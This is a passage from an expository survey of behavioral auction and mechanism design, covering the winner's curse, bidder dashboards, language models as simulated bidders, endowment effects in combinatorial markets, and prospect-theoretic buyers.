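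With two bidders, Alice learns nothing useful from the clock about Bob's wallet before she has to commit. The auction ends as soon as he leaves, so she still has to work out in advance what his leaving would mean. With three bidders, the two who remain after the first exit can use what they learn from it. Suppose Alice has 30 dollars, Bob 20 and Cara 10, and the prize is the contents of all three wallets. In equilibrium, everyone initially plans to leave at three times their own amount. Cara leaves at 30, so the others can infer that she has 10. Bob then plans to leave at 20 + 20 + 10 = 50, and Alice wins wallets containing 60 dollars for 50.

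But seeing Cara leave helps only people who draw the right conclusion from it. If all three bidders are fully cursed and ignore departures, each stays until the price is 100 dollars more than their own amount. Alice then pays 120 dollars for something worth 60. Whether an ascending auction reduces the winner's curse therefore depends on whether people learn more from events they have seen than from events they have to imagine. In Louis's experiment with barrels of apples, about a third of participants learned more from events they had seen.

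Dan Levin, John Kagel and Jean-François Richard tested ascending auctions with common values in 1996. Shah and colleagues report that the winner's curse was less severe than in sealed first-price auctions, and that the ascending format raised more revenue only if bidders had learned to avoid the worst mistakes. This fits Eyster and Rabin's point about disclosure, since a bidder who drops out reveals some of what they know.

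The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing other bidders drop out, because the payment rule also changes. A sealed second-price auction would be the better comparison.

### Showing bidders the consequences

A seller who wants to keep a first-price auction can try to do some of the bidders' reasoning for them. Some online advertising markets provide dashboards that show what different bids are likely to achieve. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025) tested whether such dashboards lead to better bids.

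Participants had to sell an item that cost them 85 coins. The lower bidder won and was paid their own bid. A computer drew the rival bid from a bell curve, and the dashboard showed participants what they needed to know about it. They therefore only had to balance a higher price against a lower chance of winning, without guessing how a rival would think. Suppose the rival's bid averages 110 with a standard deviation of 10. A participant who asks 95 wins 93 percent of the time and earns 9.3 coins on average. One who asks 105 wins 69 percent of the time but earns 13.8 coins on average.

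One display showed the chance of winning with each bid, much as commercial dashboards do. Two others showed the expected profit for sellers with various costs, one as curves and the other as a coloured grid. Participants who saw profits chose significantly better bids than those who saw only the chance of winning. The grid gave the best results, though not significantly better than the curves.

Even with the better displays, participants asked for too little. Their average bids stayed close to their cost and barely responded to changes in the competition. Some said they preferred to be sure of winning. In a follow-up experiment, training improved bids when each bid had a certain result, but the improvement disappeared when the results became uncertain again. This suggests that difficulty reading the display was not the main problem.

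These errors also matter to a designer who uses bids to estimate sellers' costs. In the example above, the seller's cost was 85, but a bid of 95 would be ideal for a seller with a cost of about 23, so a designer who assumed perfect bidding would badly underestimate the cost. Kayongo and colleagues cut the average squared error in such estimates to about a tenth by allowing for random mistakes and a dislike of risk. The designer still needed a model of how people err, even though the dashboard removed the need for bidders to reason about rivals.

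### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether a designer could try out auctions on language models before paying for experiments with people. They tested five models, released in 2024 and 2025, and told each to maximise its expected profit.

In auctions with private values, clock auctions produced smaller bidding errors than sealed bids wherever there were enough usable bids to compare. GPT-4o's average error was 10.7 percent of the average value with sealed bids and 0.8 percent with a clock. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was almost perfect with sealed bids. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy immediately and never completed the steps, so there were no bids to analyse.

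The models' mistakes were a less reliable guide to the kind of mistake people make. In one experiment, people bid above their value 67 percent of the time in sealed second-price auctions and below it only 6 percent of the time. When GPT-4o was wrong, it usually bid too little. Describing the sealed auction as a clock auction made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku more accurate on average but made Gemini 2.0 Flash less accurate.

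With common values, every model, including GPT-5-mini, made large errors. Shah and colleagues examined GPT-4o in more detail by varying the number of bidders in sealed auctions where each bidder received a noisy signal of the item's worth. The table shows the winner's average profit.

| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | −2.54 | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 0.07 |
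| 6 | −5.46 | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | −2.83 |

People show the same pattern. In a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, though the two sets of figures come from different designs. But cursedness alone can't explain GPT-4o's losses. In Shah and colleagues' common-value set-up, the item was worth between 20 and 29, or 24.5 on average. An average loss of 5.55 therefore means that winners paid about 30, which is more than the item could be worth and more than even a fully cursed bidder would pay.

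Shah and colleagues didn't test a clock auction with common values, so their results don't show whether watching rivals leave would have reduced these losses. They recommend using models only to screen designs by how hard bidders are likely to find them, then measuring the size and direction of mistakes in experiments with people. Newer models may bid differently, and the results from GPT-5-mini suggest that a model that makes fewer mistakes can be a worse stand-in for people.

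### Revenue when bidders meet only a weak standard

A seller can work out how much revenue she is sure to get from bidders who meet some minimal standard of good sense, without modelling their mistakes or making them less likely. Zhang (2024), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, revised in October 2026, uses a standard that many automated bidding programs are built to meet. It requires that, in hindsight, no single fixed bid, used every time, would have earned the bidder more on average.

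This standard allows behaviour that a rational bidder would avoid. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and two bidders in a first-price auction both know which. They bid 0 when it is worthless and 1/3 when it is worth 1, so each earns 1/6 on average. A positive fixed bid below 1/3 would win only worthless items. A fixed bid above 1/3 would always win, but would earn less than 1/6 because the bidder would also pay for worthless items. The bidders therefore meet the standard, although either could earn more by bidding slightly above 1/3 only when the item is worth 1.

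Zhang calculates the lowest average revenue consistent with this standard, whatever the bidders know about the item. The following figures are for an item that is worth the same to every bidder, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Bidders | Guaranteed revenue under the weak standard | Guaranteed revenue with rational bidders |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.167 |
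| 10 | 0.192 | 0.237 |

In the worst case, all bidders submit the same bid, and with two bidders they bid zero whenever the item is worth less than about 0.67. A reserve price of 0.148 raises the guarantee with two bidders to 0.106. But a reserve of 0.5 or more removes the guarantee, because bidders who never take part then also meet the standard.

The seller doesn't need to know much about the item's value either. If she knows only that the value averages 0.5 and never exceeds 1, Zhang's formula still guarantees her 0.040 from two bidders without a reserve price.

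By this measure, the ascending auction does badly. Zhang shows that neither it nor the sealed second-price auction guarantees any revenue. One bidder can always bid the maximum while everyone else bids zero. The first bidder gets the item for nothing, and the others could win only by paying at least the item's maximum possible value. A first-price auction prevents this because the high bidder would have to pay her own bid.

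A seller concerned about the worst case may therefore prefer a first-price auction, even though people find it harder to bid well in one. How much weight she gives the worst case should depend on who is bidding. People don't seem to settle easily into such one-sided equilibria. In Avery and Kagel's experiment, the bidder who would get an extra dollar for winning did so far less often than the one-sided equilibrium predicts.

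Some cursed bidders meet Zhang's standard. If Alice and Bob are fully cursed and bid for two wallets in a second-price auction, each earns $8.33 on average, while Alice would average nothing with any fixed bid. With four or more wallets, fully cursed bidders fail the standard because they lose money and would do better by always bidding zero. GPT-4o's winners in the first-price auctions fail it for the same reason.

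## Owners who overvalue what they hold, and buyers who dislike uncertainty

Auction theory normally assumes that an item is worth the same to a person whether or not she owns it. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch randomly gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About half should have wanted the other item, but 90 percent of each group kept what they had. The economist Richard Thaler had already named this tendency the endowment effect.

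Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler measured the endowment effect by giving 6-dollar mugs to half of a class at Cornell University. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren (2018) recount in *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect* that the median owner wanted 5.25 dollars for a mug, while the median student without one would pay 2.25. With 22 mugs among 44 students, about 11 should have been sold, but Goldner reports that only one to five were.

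The usual explanation is loss aversion: people weigh losses more than gains of the same size. Suppose a mug is worth 3.50 dollars and losses weigh one and a half times as much as gains. An owner then wants 5.25 dollars for it, while a buyer, who feels the payment as a loss, offers only 2.33. The hassle of trading doesn't seem to explain the reluctance to sell, because students traded as often as theory predicts when the experimenters replaced the mugs with vouchers.

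Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that it should appear only where people don't expect to trade, and Babaioff and colleagues cite supporting experiments by John List and by Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, a dealer who buys to resell should hardly show it. Katherine Burson and colleagues found in 2013 that the effect is weaker when people hold several units of a good, which matters for any model of markets with many items.

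### A sale without stable prices

Babaioff and colleagues asked whether this bias could help a market settle. Suppose Fay and Hugo are the only buyers at a house clearance, where a lamp, a desk and a rug are for sale. The table shows what each bundle is worth to them in dollars.

| Bundle | Fay | Hugo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lamp | 20 | 30 |
| Desk | 30 | 30 |
| Rug | 30 | 20 |
| Lamp and desk | 50 | 40 |
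| Lamp and rug | 40 | 40 |
| Desk and rug | 40 | 50 |
| All three | 50 | 50 |

The Walrasian equilibrium the seller would like does not exist. It would set a price for each item so that both buyers get the bundle they find most profitable and any unsold item is free. Suppose such prices existed, and let P be the sum of the three. Fay's profit must be at least what she would get from the lamp and desk, and at least what she would get from the rug, so it is at least the average of the two, 40 − P/2. Hugo's profit must likewise be at least the average of what he would get from the lamp and from the desk and rug, which is also 40 − P/2. Their combined profit would then be at least 80 − P. But no division of the items creates more than 70 dollars of value, so they can gain at most 70 − P.

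Now suppose owners multiply the value of what they hold by α, while other items add as much as before. If v(T) is the original value of a bundle T, someone who owns S values T at

v(T) + (α − 1)·v(T ∩ S)

where T ∩ S is the part of T that she already owns. Give Fay the lamp and desk and Hugo the rug, with prices of 20 for the lamp, 30 for the desk and 20 for the rug. The next table shows Fay's profit from some of her options when α = 1.5.

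| Fay's choice | Profit by original values | Profit as she perceives it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the lamp and desk | 0 | 25 |
| Keep only the desk | 0 | 15 |
| Swap both for the rug | 10 | 10 |
| Swap the desk for the rug | 0 | 10 |
| Swap the lamp for the rug | −10 | 5 |

Fay keeps what she has. Hugo perceives a profit of 10 from the rug and can't do better with anything else, so these prices are stable. Slightly different prices are stable for any α of at least 9/7, or about 1.29. But by their original values, Fay and Hugo would each gain 10 dollars from a different purchase, and they don't switch only because they are attached to what they own.

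### What attachment guarantees

Babaioff and colleagues prove that α = 2 is enough whenever values are submodular, meaning that an item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. They start from an allocation that nobody could improve by moving a single item to another buyer. They price each item at the original value its owner would lose by giving up only that item. In the example, the prices are 20, 30 and 20.

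At these prices nobody wants to add an item, because it would be worth no more to her than to its present owner. Nobody wants to give items up either, even to replace them, because the attachment she would lose is by itself worth at least their price. The same prices stay stable for any larger α, so the seller doesn't need to know exactly how attached people are. In some submodular markets an α below 1.5 is not enough, and Babaioff and colleagues left open how large α must be in the worst case, between 1.5 and 2.

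An equilibrium of this kind always achieves at least 1/α of the highest possible welfare, or half when α = 2, with welfare measured by the original, unbiased values. The equilibrium allocation has the highest total value possible under the owners' inflated values, and that total is α times its original welfare. Any other allocation is worth at least as much under the inflated values as under the original ones, so its original welfare is at most α times that of the equilibrium.

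The guarantee allows real losses. Suppose Hugo owns a painting worth 70 dollars to him and 90 to Fay. With α = 2, he values it at 140, so he keeps it when the price is 100. Welfare is then 70 instead of 90. The definition even allows Hugo to have paid 100 for the painting, more than its original value to him, whereas nobody in the house clearance pays more than the original value.

Owners sometimes have good reason to be attached to what they hold. Babaioff and colleagues mention a shop that has paid to advertise its new address and so prefers to stay there. If the extra value is real, welfare should include it, and by that measure the equilibrium allocation is the best possible.

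These results show that stable prices exist but not how to reach them. The seller must know how much every bundle is worth to every buyer, and the number of questions needed to find a suitable allocation can grow exponentially with the number of items. The model also inflates the value only of items people already hold. Babaioff and colleagues ask whether bidders in an ascending auction would become attached to items they are only provisionally winning.

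### Other forms of attachment

Multiplying the value of what a buyer holds by α doesn't always produce stable prices. Suppose two buyers want three identical items, and each values one item at 100 dollars, two at 102 and all three at 117. If one buyer has two items and α = 2, giving one up lowers her value by 4 dollars, so she will keep both only if each is priced at 4 dollars or less. But at those prices the other buyer, who has one item, would buy both, since they would add 17 dollars to his value and cost at most 8. If one buyer has all three, she will keep them only if each is priced at 30 dollars or less, and the other buyer would then want one because he values it at 100. For any α, however large, there is a similar market with no stable prices.

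Ezra, Feldman and Friedler (2019) respond in *A General Framework for Endowment Effects in Combinatorial Markets* by allowing other kinds of attachment. They require only that losing something hurts at least as much as gaining it would have pleased, and that owning some items doesn't change how much others would add. Under these two conditions, an owner of X values a bundle Y at

v(Y) + g(X ∩ Y)

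where g is the extra value from attachment, and no part of X has a larger g than the whole. In the model with α = 2, g is simply the original value of the part she keeps.

In another version, a person who loses part of what she owns feels an extra loss equal to that part's value on its own, as if she had forgotten that she keeps the rest. Giving up one of two items would then cost their owner 102 dollars, 2 in original value and 100 in attachment. Prices of 51 for each of her items and 100 for the other buyer's are now stable.

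Ezra and colleagues prove that this version yields stable prices for a class of values called XOS, which includes all submodular ones. An XOS buyer could have several possible projects, each giving every item a fixed value, and pick the best project for the items she has. From any starting allocation, their procedure finds an equilibrium with at least as much welfare. Every such equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare, again measured by the buyers' original values. The seller needs to know those values, but the same prices would remain stable if the buyers' attachment were stronger.

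If buyers' values are only subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, some markets with m items have no stable prices unless attachment inflates values by more than a factor on the order of √m. But if the seller can tie items into fixed bundles, and attachment at least doubles the value of what people own, the allocation with the highest welfare has stable prices, whatever the buyers' values.

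A seller can also make an allocation stable by charging owners less than other buyers, even if no one overvalues what they hold. At the house clearance, suppose the lamp costs 20 and the desk 30 for everyone, while the rug costs Hugo 10 and Fay 30. If Fay has the lamp and desk and Hugo has the rug, neither can gain by changing what they buy, even at their original values. In *Two-Price Equilibrium*, Feldman, Shabtai and Wolfenfeld (2021) prove that the welfare of such an allocation is at least 1/(1 + d) of the best possible, where d is the sum of the price differences divided by the allocation's welfare. Here d is 20/70, which guarantees about 78 percent of the best possible welfare, though this allocation achieves all of it.

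### Distorted probabilities

Owners' attachment to what they hold can stabilise a market, but when buyers distort probabilities, a standard selling method can stop being the best one. Myerson showed that a seller facing one buyer does best with a single price if the buyer is risk-neutral, meaning that she judges a gamble by its average result. This no longer holds if she gives uncertain outcomes too little weight.

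The models of such buyers come from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. The full theory includes loss aversion and a declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses. Most of the work on mechanisms keeps only its distortion of probabilities, and assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. If a gamble can yield u₁, u₂, … in increasing order, its perceived value is

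u₁ + (u₂ − u₁)·w(p₂) + (u₃ − u₂)·w(p₃) + …

where pᵢ is the chance of getting at least uᵢ, and w is a function that turns probabilities into weights. For example, suppose someone will receive 1 or 2 dollars with equal probability and has w(x) = x². The first dollar is certain, and she gives the second a weight of 1/4, so she values the gamble at 1.25 dollars instead of 1.50.

This can explain the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If people weigh probabilities correctly, no values they assign to these sums can justify both choices. With w(x) = x³, the first gamble is worth only about $0.97 million, less than the certain $1 million, while the 10 percent chance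 of $5 million is still worth more than the 11 percent chance of $1 million.

### A lottery that raises revenue

In *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer*, Chawla, Goldner and colleagues (2017) study sellers facing buyers who dislike uncertainty. In their main example, scaled up here to dollars, the buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best single price is $50, which half of buyers accept, for an average revenue of $25.

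Now the seller adds a second option, a lottery that gives the buyer a 50 percent chance of getting the item for 37.50 and otherwise costs nothing. Someone who values the item at 60 gains 10 by buying it outright. If she is risk-neutral, the lottery is worth 22.50 × 1/2 = 11.25 to her, so she chooses the lottery. If her weighting function is w(x) = x², the lottery is worth only 22.50 × 1/4 = 5.63, so she buys the item outright for 50.

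| Offer | Revenue from a risk-neutral buyer | Revenue if w(x) = x² |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of 50 only | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Price of 50 plus the lottery | 23.44 | 26.04 |

The lottery attracts buyers who wouldn't pay 50. If buyers were risk-neutral, it would also draw away too many who would have paid the full price, but aversion to uncertainty keeps most of them from switching. Average welfare rises from 37.50 to 39.15, counting each chance at its true probability. Buyers also gain, with or without the distortion, because they can still buy at 50 and those who choose the lottery are actually better off with it.

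The more a buyer dislikes uncertainty, the easier she is to exploit. The seller can offer a long list of options at slightly different prices, where paying a little less means a slightly lower chance of getting the item. If the buyer hates even small risks, she picks the highest price she can afford. Chawla and colleagues prove that the seller can collect almost everything the item is worth to her, but this takes extreme aversion. If values lie between 1 and 2 and the seller is to fall short by only roughly 10 percent, she would have to treat a 90 percent chance as less than one in a million, which they call unrealistic.

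### When the seller doesn't know the distortion

To choose the right lottery, the seller has to know the buyer's weighting function w, which the buyer herself could hardly describe. A single price involves no uncertainty, so buyers respond to it in the same way whatever their weighting functions, and the seller only has to know how their values are distributed.

Chawla and colleagues prove that the best single price earns at least a fraction β of the highest possible revenue if (1 − x)·w(x) is at least β for some probability x. This holds because a mechanism can't earn too much from options with a low chance of getting the item, since it could sell the same buyers a higher chance. Options with a high chance are nearly certain sales, for which a single price works well. For w(x) = x², the worst-case guarantee is only 4/27, or about 15 percent, but in the example the single price earns 96 percent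 as much as the offer with the lottery.

Knowledge of w matters much more when the buyer doesn't yet know what she will want. Suppose the seller will have a second item next week. Its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and she will learn it only then. The seller can charge more for today's item by promising her the second one free. That promise is worth $50 to a risk-neutral buyer, but only $33.33 to a buyer with w(x) = x². A seller who doesn't know w will lose the second buyer by adding $50 to today's price, or undercharge the first by adding only $33.33. Chawla and colleagues prove that letting the buyer choose from a list of price combinations doesn't solve the problem in general, because no such list guarantees a fixed fraction of the best revenue for every w, even when extreme risk aversion is ruled out.

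In experiments, people usually give too much weight to small chances of large gains. Liu, Miller and Psomas (2019) show in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* that a seller could earn any amount from a buyer who is optimistic in this way. Suppose a buyer treats a 10 percent chance as 20 percent, and the seller offers a bet in which the buyer wins 100 dollars with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 25. She thinks the bet is fair, since 100 × 0.2 = 25 × 0.8, but she loses 12.50 on average. The bet would still seem fair to her if the stakes were a thousand times larger, and the seller can make it part of a sale by giving the goods free to anyone who takes it.

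Forbidding the seller to charge anyone more than the goods are worth doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues describe a seller who offers many small bets one after another, each of which the buyer expects to win, until her losses equal the value of the goods. *Gacha Game* (2022) models a related sale, in which a buyer keeps paying until she gets the good at a random time and can't commit to future payments.

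No practical mechanism can match unlimited revenue, so Liu and colleagues restrict how the seller may use chance. They then compare the best mechanism of each permitted kind with a simple one that uses fixed prices, selling the items either separately or all together, whichever earns more. Selling them together often works well when there are many items, because their total worth is easier to predict than the worth of each one.

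The simple mechanism earns at least a sixth of what any mechanism could earn from a risk-neutral buyer, if the items' values are independent and additive. Its revenue is the same for every w because it involves no randomness. It also earns at least a sixth of the best revenue possible from selling random selections of items at fixed prices, as long as the possible selections are nested, meaning each contains all the smaller ones. The seller doesn't need to know w to get this guarantee.

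If instead the goods are certain but the payment is random and never negative, the seller can exploit only optimists, and the guarantee weakens as buyers become more optimistic. With lotteries like the one in the example, where the buyer either gets the goods and pays or gets nothing and pays nothing, the guarantee weakens as buyers become more pessimistic. It disappears for a buyer with w(x) = x², because she gives very small chances almost no weight. The 15 percent guarantee for a single item still holds for her.
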